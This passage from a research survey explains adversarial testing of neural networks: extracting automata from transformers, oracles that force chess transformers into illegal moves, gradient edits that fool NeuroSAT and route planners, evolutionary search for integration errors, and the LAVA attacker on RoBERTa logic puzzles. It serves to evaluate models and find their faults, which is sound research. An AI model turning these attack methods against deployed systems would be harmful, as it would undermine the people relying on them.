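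In the experiments, this method found misclassified strings faster than random testing, and faster than extracting a complete automaton and then checking it. It also often found whole families of errors. If the path to a wrongly accepted string passes through a loop in the automaton, the attacker can repeat the loop any number of times and test the longer strings on the network. A family like this points to a fault in what the network has learned rather than an isolated error.

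A tester can also search for violations of a rule that describes only part of the task. For example, a finite automaton cannot recognise the language of valid XML documents, but it can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere later. Any document that fails this check is invalid. A network that never violates such a rule may still make other mistakes.

### Automata from transformers

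A transformer does not pass a state vector from one symbol to the next, so researchers had to adapt the method. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then extracted an automaton from the recurrent network. For eight of their sixteen languages, the transformer classified every string in their data correctly and the automaton gave the same answers. On parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, the transformer did no better than guessing. The automaton still matched 99.6 percent of its answers, so the extraction had captured the transformer's incorrect rule quite accurately.

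Extraction worked less well on a transformer that had to recognise binary numbers divisible by 3. The transformer was right 48 percent of the time, and the extracted automaton agreed with it on 69 percent of the strings. The automaton had around 30 states, although the true rule needs only three. Zhang and colleagues take such large automata as a sign that the transformer had memorised strings instead of learning the pattern. However, with only 69 percent agreement, the automaton may be weak evidence about the transformer.

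Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton obtained in this way describes the imitation and not the transformer. They instead group the activations of the transformer itself, taken just before it produces its output. Their method extracts *Moore machines*, automata that label each state instead of only accepting or rejecting. They trained small one-layer transformers on seven languages, three times each, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100.

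The extraction returned the correct automaton in 19 of the 21 runs. Two of those 19 runs were on parity, which the transformers had not learned. These transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and were right less than half the time near the end of the test strings. The extraction found nothing wrong because it explored only short strings, which the transformers handled correctly. A correct automaton is therefore weak evidence that a network is exact, even when the extraction method reads the network's internal states.

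Adriaensen and Maene also used extraction to examine how researchers train and score such networks. Some studies train only on valid strings. If the language is strings made up entirely of 1s, a network trained this way never sees a 0 and does not learn that a 0 makes a string invalid. This was visible in the extracted machines, which lacked the state a machine should enter once a string has broken the rule. They add that a network can get a perfect result on one common score even if it has learned the wrong language, because the score leaves out everything after the first symbol the network marks as invalid.

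### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

Chess has too many positions to extract a complete automaton, but a program can still check whether each move is legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on records of games. These records give each move as a starting square and a destination, such as e2e4, without showing the board. The model has to infer where the pieces are and how they may move from the sequence of moves.

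Balogh and Jelasity call a model *sound* if it continues every legal sequence of moves with a legal move whenever one exists. Soundness is exactness for this task, except that a position usually has many acceptable answers. A model can be sound without knowing all the rules, for instance if it never castles. A single illegal move shows that a model is not sound, whereas a Go program that loses to an attacker trained to beat it has not broken any rule.

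They trained 24 models of the GPT-2 design, each with 86 million parameters. The training data came in six sets:

- 500,000, 2 million or 10 million games of random legal moves
- 500,000 high-quality games from a database called Millionbase
- 8 million games in which the chess engine Stockfish played white against engines of varying strength
- 16 million games between people on the website Lichess

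They trained four models on each set. One learned to predict the next move in the record, as language models usually do. Another learned to give equal probability to every legal continuation, so that it would learn which moves are legal and not just which ones good players choose. The other two combined these methods with an extra task, reading the position of the pieces from the model's internal states.

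In each test the attacker played white and the model played black. The attacker itself made only legal moves, so every position was a valid input. Balogh and Jelasity started 1,000 games per model from different ten-move openings taken from its training data, and the model always played its most probable move. They compared five ways of choosing white's moves:

| Attacker | White's move | Model access |
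|---|---|---|
| Illegal move oracle | The legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply | Probabilities |
| Board state oracle | The legal move after which a classifier reading the model's internal states makes the largest error about the board | Internal states |
| Adversarial detours | The legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability | Probabilities |
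| Sequence model move | The legal move to which the model gives the highest probability | Probabilities |
| Random move | Any legal move | Answers only |

The adversarial detours come from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes new ways to measure whether a model has recovered the rules behind its data.

None of the 24 models was sound. The next-move model trained on 10 million random games played legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in games it had not seen, but it failed in 67.3 percent of games against random moves and 97.2 percent against the illegal move oracle. The comparable model trained on Lichess games failed in 10.7 percent of games against random moves and just under 40 percent against the oracle.

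These totals include playing an illegal move, marking the game as over when it is not, and producing something that is not a move at all. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of the models abruptly began failing once a game passed that length, which probably explains much of the failure rate against random moves. For the model trained on 10 million random games, illegal moves or false endings occurred in about 26 percent of games against random moves and about 95 percent of games against the oracle.

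The oracle's effect is clearer from illegal moves alone. Against random moves, this model made about 53 moves per game. If each had an independent 99.86 percent chance of being legal, the share of games with an illegal move would be

1 − 0.9986⁵³ ≈ 0.07

The actual share was 9.3 percent, so the ordinary score predicted performance against random play fairly well. Against the oracle, the share was 44.5 percent, and the games were about half as long.

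Balogh and Jelasity repeated the tests on 24 models of the newer LLaMA design. These models could still play legal moves after move 150 and made most of their errors before it. The table gives the percentage of games in which they failed:

| Training games | Next move: random play | Next move: oracle | All legal moves: random play | All legal moves: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 94.4 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 100 |
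| Random, 2 million | 89.9 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Random, 10 million | 70.3 | 97.9 | 83.9 | 100 |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 85.3 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 30.3 | 83.8 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 22.9 | 65.9 | 88.8 | 99.6 |

Models trained on all legal moves play longer games, so the comparison that makes them seem worse is misleading. Among the GPT-2 models trained on Lichess games, the all-legal-moves model's games against random play averaged 132 moves, compared with 50 for the next-move model. A model that imitates good players presumably defeats a random opponent quickly and has fewer chances to make a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the longer games that training on all legal moves teaches the rules better.

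The models trained on real games look the most reliable only when play starts from familiar positions. Balogh and Jelasity tested the Lichess next-move model again after openings of random legal moves. The oracle's success rate rose from just under 40 percent to 66.7 percent with 20 such moves and to 86.4 percent with 60. Failures against random play rose from 10.7 to 49.5 percent. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained to play good moves steers the game back towards positions like those in its training data, where its knowledge of the rules is better.

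### Why the choice of attacker matters

Most of the chess attackers did worse than random moves. Against the next-move model trained on 10 million random games, the board state oracle succeeded in 54.1 percent of games and adversarial detours in 51.6 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for random moves. A tester who used only these two attackers would have thought the model was safer than it was.

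The failure of the board state oracle is surprising because this attacker uses the model's internal states, and Quirke and Barez had been able to predict an adder's mistakes in that way. The oracle uses a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the contents of each square from the chess model's internal states. The oracle chooses moves that make the probe's predictions wrong, on the assumption that the model will then be wrong about which moves are legal. It did make the probe's predictions wrong, but the model often still made a legal move.

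The probe and the model's choice of move were largely independent. In the Lichess model trained with the extra board-reading task, the probe read almost every square correctly in ordinary games, yet the illegal move oracle still succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Of the illegal moves that the board state oracle forced from this model, only 2.3 percent were legal on the board the probe read. The model usually contained the information needed to reject these moves but did not use it. A correct representation inside a network therefore does not show that its answers are correct.

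The illegal move oracle is effective but slow, because it tries every legal move on the model before choosing one. When the models sampled their moves from the four most probable options at each step, an oracle game against the next-move model trained on 10 million random games took about 29 seconds of computing time, and a game of random moves took about 0.9 seconds. Random play produced no error in about 30 percent of games, but it still took only about 1.3 seconds per error found, compared with about 30 seconds for the oracle. Random play is therefore the faster way to find a single error here. The oracle shows how easily an opponent can force an error from a given position, and it matters more for models that rarely fail against random play.

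The oracle remained the strongest attacker, or close to it, when the models sampled their moves. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the oracle leads models into regions where they have learned the rules poorly, rather than just exploiting isolated errors.

### From small networks to language models

Researchers can retrain a small network with one thing changed and attack it again, which is usually too expensive with a large language model. Increasing the training data for the GPT-2 next-move models from 500,000 to 10 million random games reduced the share of games with an illegal move from 60.9 to 9.3 percent against random play, but only from 84.2 to 44.5 percent against the oracle. False endings became more common, so the oracle's overall success rate hardly changed, falling from 99.6 to 97.2 percent. In this experiment, more data reduced the errors found by random testing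 much more than those found by search.

These failure rates are weak evidence of how often a current language model fails. The networks learned a single task from scratch and had to answer immediately. A large language model's training text includes explanations of chess and of e-mail addresses, and the model can often write out the position or run a program before answering, so it may avoid these errors or make different ones. The experiments show that a network can pass a large test set and still break a simple rule, so a language model with a high score may do the same.

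Extraction is also hard to scale up. The networks in these experiments used between two and a few dozen symbols, whereas a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of *tokens*, the words and word fragments it reads. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a tester who sees only a model's answers cannot try every string, even up to a modest length. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. They conclude that verification is practical only for sets of inputs whose structure lets a method check many strings at once.

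They propose approximating a transformer with a *weighted automaton*, which attaches a number to each transition and so can represent probabilities. Their construction covers one layer of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from earlier tokens. Attention computes a weighted average, which a recurrent network can also compute by keeping running totals. An algorithm then builds a table of the recurrent network's outputs, with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, and searches for a small automaton that approximately reproduces the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, beginnings of up to two tokens already require about 2.5 billion rows, and large language models have many layers of attention.

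Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test that uses only samples of a model's output to check whether its output probabilities are close, in total, to those of some weighted automaton. If the model passes, a tester can study the automaton in its place. But the test allows a small total difference, which may all be on rare strings, including ones the automaton gets right and the model gets wrong.

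## Experiments on networks trained to solve mathematical problems

Networks have also learned to solve mathematical problems whose answers are easy to check but can be hard to find. In 2021, two groups searched for problems that such networks get wrong. Geisler and colleagues used gradients to find failures in networks that classify logical formulas and plan routes. Welleck and colleagues searched for failures in a network that integrates functions, with an evolutionary method that uses only the network's answers.

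### Satisfiability and the travelling salesperson problem

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula made of clauses is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Each clause consists of *literals*, which are variables or their negations, and is true when at least one of its literals is true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

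The travelling salesperson problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a map once. In the yes-or-no version, the question is whether there is a round trip no longer than a given length.

Anyone can quickly check a proposed assignment or measure a proposed route, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that these two problems and tens of thousands of others can be translated into one another, so either all of them have a fast method or none does. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists, and it remains open.

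The difficulty of these problems also limits the training data, because a network needs many formulas with known answers and an exact solver takes too long on large random formulas. A program can instead build each formula together with its answer, but Gal Yehuda and colleagues argued in 2020 that any fast program of this kind covers only an easier part of the problem. Geisler and colleagues point out that the test set often comes from the same program as the training set. A network can then score well by relying on a superficial feature of the easy formulas.

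### Changing a formula without changing its answer

Geisler and colleagues get beyond the original data by starting from a solved formula and editing it in ways that provably keep the answer. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

It is true when a and c are true and b is false. The true literals are then a, c and "not b", and each clause contains one of them. As long as every clause keeps a literal from this list, an attacker can add or delete any others, and the same assignment still solves the formula. Deleting b from the first clause gives

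(a) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

This formula is still satisfiable, but the edit removed the only other solution, in which b alone is true. Edits like this can leave a network with far fewer solutions to find.

The rule forbids deleting "a" from the first clause, because the chosen assignment would no longer satisfy the formula. If the attacker deleted it anyway and also deleted "not c" from the third clause, "b" would have to be both true and false.

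Two further changes keep an unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The attacker can delete literals, as long as each clause keeps at least one, because this never makes a clause easier to satisfy. The attacker can also add clauses, because the original clauses still contradict one another.

### Adding a city to a route

A new city usually changes the best route, but under one condition the new best route is easy to work out. Call the extra distance from visiting a new city Z between cities A and B the detour:

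detour(A, B) = distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) − distance(A, B)

Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the best route, and a detour through Z adds less distance between them than between any other two cities. Then the best new route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

To see why, let L be the length of the old best route and L′ the length of the new one. Inserting Z between P and Q gives a valid route, so L′ ≤ L + detour(P, Q). Let R and S be the neighbours of Z on the new best route. Removing Z leaves a valid route through the old cities, so L ≤ L′ − detour(R, S). Together these inequalities give detour(R, S) ≤ detour(P, Q). Since P and Q have the shortest detour of any pair, R and S must be P and Q.

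For example, the shortest route through four cities at the corners of a square with 1 km sides is 4 km. If a new city lies 100 metres inside the square from the middle of the southern side, visiting it between the two southern corners adds about 20 metres. The next shortest detour adds about 540 metres, so the best new route is about 4.02 km. A city in the exact centre would not meet the condition, because the detour from each of the four sides is the same length.

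### The gradient attack

These rules define which edits are allowed, and the attacker still has to find the harmful ones. The gradient attack on formulas works with partial edits until the last step:

1. The attacker writes the formula as a table with a row for every literal and a column for every clause. An entry is 1 if the clause contains the literal and 0 if it does not.
2. It represents each possible edit as a number between 0 and 1, so a literal can be, say, 30 percent present in a clause. All edits start at 0.
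3. It calculates how each edit affects the loss, which is larger the less probability the network gives to the correct answer. It then changes all the edits a little in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It brings the edits back within the limits. Each must lie between 0 and 1, their total must stay within a budget, such as 5 percent of the number of literals in the formula, and none may break the rules that preserve the answer.
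5. After up to 500 repetitions, it treats each number as the probability of making that edit in full. It draws 19 sets of whole edits at random, adds a set made up of the edits with the highest numbers, and keeps whichever set gives the highest loss.

Cities can move smoothly across a map, so the route attack needs no partial edits. The attacker moves the added cities along the gradient. If a city no longer meets the detour condition, the attacker nudges it back, and leaves it out if that fails.

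### How NeuroSAT failed

Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT in 2019. According to *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (2024), it was the first network to learn satisfiability from formulas and answers alone. NeuroSAT treats a formula as a graph that links each clause to its literals. The network passes information between clauses and literals along these links for 26 rounds, then uses a vote from each literal to predict whether the formula is satisfiable.

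Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on 50,000 formulas with 10 to 40 variables. A generator added random clauses to each formula until an exact solver found it unsatisfiable, then kept two versions, with and without the last clause. Half of the formulas were therefore satisfiable, and each differed from an unsatisfiable one by a single clause.

The network classified 89.1 percent of new formulas correctly and recognised 79 percent of the satisfiable ones. When the attack could change up to 5 percent of the literals, the network recognised 26 percent of satisfiable formulas after a single gradient step and fewer than 20 percent after the full attack. With the limit cut to 0.2 percent, or one literal in 500, it still recognised fewer than half.

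Random edits with the 5 percent budget lowered the figure only from 79 to 74 percent. This comparison favours the attack somewhat, because the attacker chose the best of 20 sets of edits while the random baseline used only one. However, Geisler and colleagues counted how many random sets it took to raise the loss as much as the full attack. On satisfiable formulas, the average was 9,532 with the 5 percent budget and 1,257 with a 1 percent budget. They stopped counting at 20,000, so the true averages may be higher.

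Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack. The network still classified about half of them correctly, even when they had 50 to 100 variables. Selsam and colleagues had suggested that NeuroSAT answers "unsatisfiable" by default and changes its answer only when it finds a solution. If so, an attacker can make it fail on a satisfiable formula by making its solutions hard to find, but an unsatisfiable formula has no solution for the network to find. Yet deleting literals made the network classify about 30 percent of unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable. It cannot have found a solution in those cases, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

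### Attacks on route planners

Geisler and colleagues attacked two networks trained to solve route problems by adding five cities to each map. The first network decides whether a map of 20 to 40 cities has a round trip no longer than a given length. The test lengths were 2 percent above or below that of the best known route, so the network had to be quite precise. When a short enough route existed, the attack usually made the network answer that there was none.

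The second network predicts which roads belong to the best route, and a simple procedure then assembles a full route from its predictions. On maps of 20 cities, an attack that added five cities made the network's routes more than 2 percent longer than the best ones. A simple rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest remaining city into the route comes within 2.3 percent of the best length on ordinary maps, so the network under attack was little better than this rule is on ordinary maps.

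The second result may understate the weakness. The attacker could not calculate gradients through the procedure that assembles the route, so it maximised the errors in the predicted roads instead. Some of those errors may not have made the final route longer. A route that is slightly too long is a milder failure than a wrong yes-or-no answer, but both show that the network is not exact.

### A wrong rule or too little computation

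Even if P and NP differ, as Fortnow firmly believes, that would not explain failures on formulas with 40 variables. It would mean that no fast method solves every formula when formulas can be of unlimited size. NeuroSAT is fast, since it runs a limited number of rounds and each takes little computation, so it would have to fail on some formulas however well it had learned. Finding such a failure would reveal little about its training. Fortnow also notes that networks could still work well on the problems people care about.

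Researchers could once rely on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve formulas with three literals per clause must grow exponentially with the number of variables. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation by a Claude model. This has no practical effect on formulas like NeuroSAT's. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

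The attack reduced NeuroSAT's overall accuracy from 81.1 to 39.4 percent, worse than guessing, even when Geisler and colleagues ran it for 64 rounds on formulas with 50 to 100 variables. Still, some of the evidence suggests that NeuroSAT stops too early, so more rounds might help. On unaltered satisfiable formulas, it usually settled on its answer after about 15 rounds. On attacked formulas, it almost never reached the right answer, and it took longer when it did.

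The attacked formulas are hard for NeuroSAT but not for conventional solvers. On 100 formulas with 50 to 100 variables, the solver Glucose took an average of 0.13 milliseconds on satisfiable formulas before the attack and 0.14 afterwards. On unsatisfiable formulas, an attack that deleted literals cut its time from 0.19 milliseconds to about 0.03.

Glucose can search for as long as a formula requires, so comparing NeuroSAT with it doesn't prove that NeuroSAT learned a wrong rule. The best evidence that it did comes from a formula with only four variables. NeuroSAT's confidence that the formula was satisfiable fell from 100 percent to 0.59 percent after the attack. Four variables allow just 16 possible assignments, so a lack of computation is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

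An exact solver takes longer on a hard problem instead of giving a wrong answer. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) describes a family of travelling salesperson problems that Hougardy and Zhong designed by hand. Concorde, an exact solver, takes over a million times longer on them than on standard problems of similar size. NeuroSAT has to answer after its last round, so a wrong answer could mean either that it ran out of time or that it learned a wrong rule.

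### An evolutionary search for integrals

Welleck and colleagues tested a transformer that Guillaume Lample and François Charton had trained in 2019 to write the integral of a function without intermediate steps. On three public test sets, the model's ten most probable answers included a correct integral for 95.6, 99.5 and 99.6 percent of the problems.

Integration can be difficult. The general method that Robert Risch published in 1969 takes more than 100 pages to describe, and nobody has implemented it in full (Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev, 2024, *AlphaIntegrator*). Differentiation, the reverse operation, only requires applying a few fixed rules, so a tester can check the network's integral by differentiating it, without knowing the correct answer. For example, the network gave sin(83x)/17 as the integral of 17 cos(83x), which is actually 17 sin(83x)/83. The derivative of the network's answer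 is 83 cos(83x)/17, which does not match the original function.

Welleck and colleagues ran this check with SymPy, an algebra program. SymPy sometimes fails to show that a derivative equals the original function, so a correct answer can look wrong. They therefore left out hyperbolic functions, which SymPy handles poorly, and counted an answer as correct if SymPy ran out of time.

Their search algorithm, SAGGA, represents a function as a tree of operations, numbers and variables. In each round it mutates a set of about 100 functions to produce 1,000 new ones. A mutation might replace a number with a random integer, change an addition to a multiplication, or add a term. SAGGA then runs the network on each new function and gives it a score:

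- 0 if the network integrates the function correctly
- 1 divided by the function's length if it does not

The search stores high-scoring failures in an archive. To choose the functions for the next round, it sorts the candidates into ten groups of similar functions and takes the highest-scoring ones from each group. It favors short functions, which makes the failures easier for a person to understand.

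Unlike the gradient attack, SAGGA cannot detect when a correctly solved function is close to a failure, because all such functions score 0. The search succeeds because failures are common. In most settings it collected 1,000 failures in three or four rounds of about four minutes each, so at least a quarter of the candidates failed. Random mutations would probably have found many failures too. The main benefit of selection is control over the kind of failure found, such as short functions or functions close to ones the network can solve.

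### What the integration network got wrong

Many of the failures were on simple functions very similar to ones that the network integrated correctly. The table shows some that SAGGA found and some from functions that Welleck and colleagues chose by hand:

| Function | Correct integral | Network's answer | Similar function it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −104 | −104x | −48x − 625 | −103 |
| 2x⁴² + 22 | 2x⁴³/43 + 22x | 2x⁴³/43 + 938x/43 | 2x⁴² + 21 |
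| 88x⁴² | 88x⁴³/43 | 8x⁴³ | 26x⁴² |
| 119ˣ | 119ˣ/ln 119 | 119ˣ⁻¹ | 30ˣ |
| x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴ | x²¹⁰/210 + x⁷⁶⁵/765 | x²⁰⁵/205 | x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately |

To measure how common such failures are, Welleck and colleagues tested simple functions with random coefficients up to 100, a range the training data covered well. The network's top answer was always correct for k₁x and k₁ ln(k₂x), but wrong for 24 to 30 percent of exponentials, sines, cosines and tangents. Integrating k₁ cos(k₂x) requires dividing k₁ by k₂, while integrating the logarithm only requires copying the coefficients into a fixed pattern. The researchers concluded that the network had not fully learned to divide.

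They also took more complicated problems that the network had solved and multiplied each by a whole number from 1 to 100. This multiplies the correct answer by the same number, but the network's top answer was wrong 16.3 percent of the time.

The network did even worse on sums. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a network that can integrate two functions should be able to integrate their sum. When Welleck and colleagues added two powers of x that the network had integrated correctly, its top answer was wrong 84.9 percent of the time. With four powers, it was wrong 99.8 percent of the time. They repeated the test with functions from the validation data, choosing short ones to keep the sums within the length of the training problems. The top answer was wrong for 15 percent of sums of two functions and 79.2 percent of sums of four.

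Some of the failures SAGGA found are poor evidence against exactness. The integral of 169 sin(4x)/x requires a special function that never appeared in the training data, and xˣ has no integral in terms of standard functions. The network's output for −100xˣ was −50x², which is wrong, but it could not have produced a correct answer. A fair test of exactness would exclude such problems or include "no such integral" among the possible answers.

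The failures might also have come from beam search, the method used to generate the network's answers. It keeps only the most promising partial answers, so it can miss the most probable complete one. Welleck and colleagues ruled this out for simple functions by increasing the number of candidates to 500. When none of the 500 was correct, the top candidate had an average probability of about 94 percent, and all 500 together had more than 99.4 percent, which left at most 0.6 percent for any correct answer.

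### Why simple integrals are clearer evidence

The integral of a constant is the constant times x, so the network only has to copy the number and write x after it. It solves much harder problems and integrates −103 correctly, so its failure on −104 is unlikely to come from a lack of computation, and theorems about hard problems do not apply to this one.

The network's full answer for −104 was x² + 2x − (x + 25)², in which the squares cancel to leave −48x − 625. A network applying the rule for constants would have no reason to write squares. Welleck and colleagues suspect that the network either has not learned the rule or does not apply it to every constant. It does not seem to be applying a single wrong rule consistently, since −103 and −104 gave different results.

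Division is a less clear case. To integrate 30 cos(39x), the network must reduce 30/39 to 10/13 without writing intermediate steps, which may require more computation than a fixed number of layers can do reliably. Ünsal and colleagues built a system that avoids this problem. A small transformer chooses the next integration rule, such as a substitution, and a separate program carries it out exactly, so the transformer doesn't have to do arithmetic.

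Ünsal and colleagues then repeated part of Welleck and colleagues' test. Their system failed on 0.2 percent of sines and none of the cosines, whereas the older network's top ten answers were all wrong about 20 percent of the time. This fits the view that arithmetic caused the older network's errors. But the new system still failed on 6.2 percent of exponentials and 14.1 percent of tangents, so arithmetic was not the only difficulty. The comparison is somewhat uneven because Ünsal and colleagues used coefficients only up to 50. The program allows only correct steps, so the system fails by finding no integral rather than by giving a wrong one.

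### Later attacks

Geisler and colleagues needed the network's gradients and the best solution to each original problem. *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (2022) describes an attack that needs neither. It changes a problem only in ways that cannot make the best solution worse, such as shortening a road. Suppose a solver finds a 100 km route, the attacker shortens a road, and the solver then returns a 105 km route. The old route is still available and is at most 100 km long, so the new route cannot be the best. The tester can establish this without finding the best route.

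This attack also works on conventional solvers, so failure under attack is not unique to neural networks. It was tested on 14 combinations of solver and problem. On some of the altered problems, the conventional solver CBC found no valid solution within the time limit, though it did not give a wrong answer.

Research has since shifted partly towards preventing failures. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends both finding and preventing failures to problems with several objectives, and describes earlier defences that train on hard problems or combine several networks. Geisler and colleagues had found that retraining NeuroSAT on attacked formulas helped only a little. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) reports that neural route planners still generally fall short of the best available methods.

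A network's mistakes matter less if it only guides an exact solver. In 2019, Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner used a simplified NeuroSAT to suggest which variables a conventional solver should try first. A bad suggestion slows the solver down but doesn't change its answer. Conventional solvers have bugs too, and since 2013 the annual SAT competition has required proofs for some of their answers.

General language models can now integrate functions without special training. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 100 problems in integration and related topics and on more than 35,000 altered versions. Some versions included extra factors equal to 1, such as sin²x + cos²x, which leave the answer unchanged, much like Geisler and colleagues' edits. Without running code, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 95 percent of the original problems and 79 percent of those with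 such factors, while the older GPT-4o solved 40 percent and 9.3 percent.

Shalyt and colleagues generated these versions without targeting any particular model's weaknesses, so a search adapted to one model might have found higher failure rates. The algebra program SymPy solved all the original problems but only 21.9 percent of the versions with extra factors equal to 1. The researchers still knew the correct answers because they had built each altered problem from one they had already solved.

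## Experiments on networks trained to deduce from written rules

Logic puzzles written in English can have exact answers if a program can translate every sentence into logic. Since 2020, researchers have trained networks on such puzzles, first to answer only true or false and later to write out each step of the deduction. An attack program trained to find failures found many in the true-or-false networks. Networks that write out their steps make far fewer errors on random puzzles, but nobody seems to have run a comparable search on them.

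### The RuleTakers task

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained networks that they called RuleTakers to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. A puzzle of this kind might have four sentences:

- Anna is tired.
- Ben is hungry.
- Tired people are slow.
- If someone is slow and hungry then they are grumpy.

The first two sentences are facts and the last two are rules. The network also receives a *query*, a statement that it must judge true or false. "Anna is slow" is true because it follows from the first fact and the first rule. The task uses the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that cannot be proved counts as false. "Anna is grumpy" is therefore false, because nothing shows that Anna is hungry, and "Anna is not grumpy" is true. Ordinary logic would leave both statements undecided, but under this assumption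 every query has a definite answer that a logic solver can work out.

Clark and colleagues generated random puzzles with up to 16 facts, nine rules and proofs of up to five steps. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on these puzzles, and it answered 99.2 percent of new questions correctly. They left open whether the network was really reasoning, and some of their tests suggested that it had not learned the exact rule.

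One test started with about 5,900 true queries and deleted each sentence of the puzzle in turn, which produced about 114,000 altered puzzles. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant to the proof, the network was right 99.6 percent of the time. When every proof depended on the deleted sentence, the correct answer changed to false, and accuracy fell to 81.2 percent. Only 18 percent of the deletions changed the answer in this way, so accuracy over all the altered puzzles was still 96.3 percent.

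Another test used hand-written rules about electrical circuits. On the largest set, the network trained on the longest proofs scored 76.7 percent, while one trained on proofs of at most one step scored 97.5 percent. Clark and colleagues traced almost all the errors to a type of question that was very rare in the training data.

### How LAVA edits a puzzle

Gaskell and colleagues searched for such failures in 2022 with a trained attacker called LAVA. It can make three kinds of edit:

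| Edit | Example | Effect on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negate the query | "Anna is slow" becomes "Anna is not slow" | Reverses it |
| Delete a sentence | Remove "Anna is tired" | "Anna is slow" becomes false |
| Replace a fact with a rule | "Anna is tired" becomes "If Ben is hungry then Anna is tired" | None, because Ben is hungry, but the proof needs an extra step |

The edits can interact. If the attacker makes the replacement in the last row and also deletes "Ben is hungry", the new rule never applies, and "Anna is slow" becomes false.

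The attacker is itself a transformer, and it learns which edits to make as follows:

1. It reads a puzzle and calculates, for each sentence, a probability of deleting it and a probability of replacing it. It also calculates a probability of negating the query.
2. It draws a set of edits at random using these probabilities, with at most three deletions and three replacements.
3. A program applies the edits to the English text and to the logical version of the puzzle, and a solver computes the new reference answer. In fewer than 2 percent of cases the solver fails because the edited rules are circular, and the researchers count the attack as unsuccessful.
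4. The target model reads the edited puzzle. The more probability it gives to the wrong answer, the higher the attacker's reward.
5. If the reward is above the recent average, training makes those edits more likely in similar puzzles. If it is below, training makes them less likely.

In symbols, training tries to maximise

sum over all sets of edits of A(edits) · log T(wrong answer | edited puzzle)

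where A is the probability that the attacker chooses those edits and T is the probability that the target model gives to the wrong answer. The attacker needs the target model's probabilities but not its weights. Most of the search happens during training, which made five passes through the data. Afterwards, the attacker can edit a new puzzle without consulting the target model. A reported budget of one attempt per puzzle therefore leaves out the many questions that the target model answered during training.

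The solver in step 3 recomputes the correct answers so that the attacker learns to find real errors. If the reward depended on the original answers, the attacker could be rewarded for changing what the correct answer is, and the target model would be marked wrong for answering the changed problem correctly. The two word-swapping attacks mentioned earlier, HotFlip and TextFooler, show how much recomputing matters, since at least 73 percent of HotFlip's apparent successes and 88 percent of TextFooler's were spurious.

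### How often the attack succeeded

The main target model, a large version of RoBERTa, answered 99.3 percent of ordinary test questions correctly. LAVA made it fail on 28.6 percent of the 20,192 test puzzles with one attempt at each. The table compares this with other attackers and with versions of LAVA that lacked one kind of edit:

| Attacker | Attack success rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| Random edits | 10.4 |
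| Random edits, favouring sentences that share words with the query | 12.1 |
| TextFooler, with recomputed answers | 10.1 |
| HotFlip, with recomputed answers | 21.5 |
| LAVA without deletions | 10.0 |
| LAVA without replacements | 10.9 |
| LAVA without negated queries | 25.1 |
| LAVA | 28.6 |

Random edits changed the puzzles about as much as LAVA's did, so the comparison is fair. Making this many edits at random would have produced a little over a third of the attack's success, and the rest came from learning which edits to make. When either deletions or replacements were removed, LAVA did no better than random edits of all three kinds. Its advantage seems to come from combining the two, for example by making one fact depend on another and then deleting the second.

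LAVA's advantage over HotFlip is smaller than its advantage over random edits, and HotFlip left the puzzles much closer to the originals. But the version of HotFlip that Gaskell and colleagues used tries many word changes on each puzzle, whereas LAVA had only one attempt.

When LAVA made sixteen attempts per puzzle and kept the most damaging one, it succeeded on nearly half of the puzzles (the paper reports 47 percent in one place and 49 percent in another). If every attempt on every puzzle had an independent 28.6 percent chance of success, sixteen attempts would defeat the network more than 99 percent of the time. The actual rate is far lower, so some puzzles must be much harder to attack than others. The paper has no random baseline for sixteen attempts, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came simply from trying more often.

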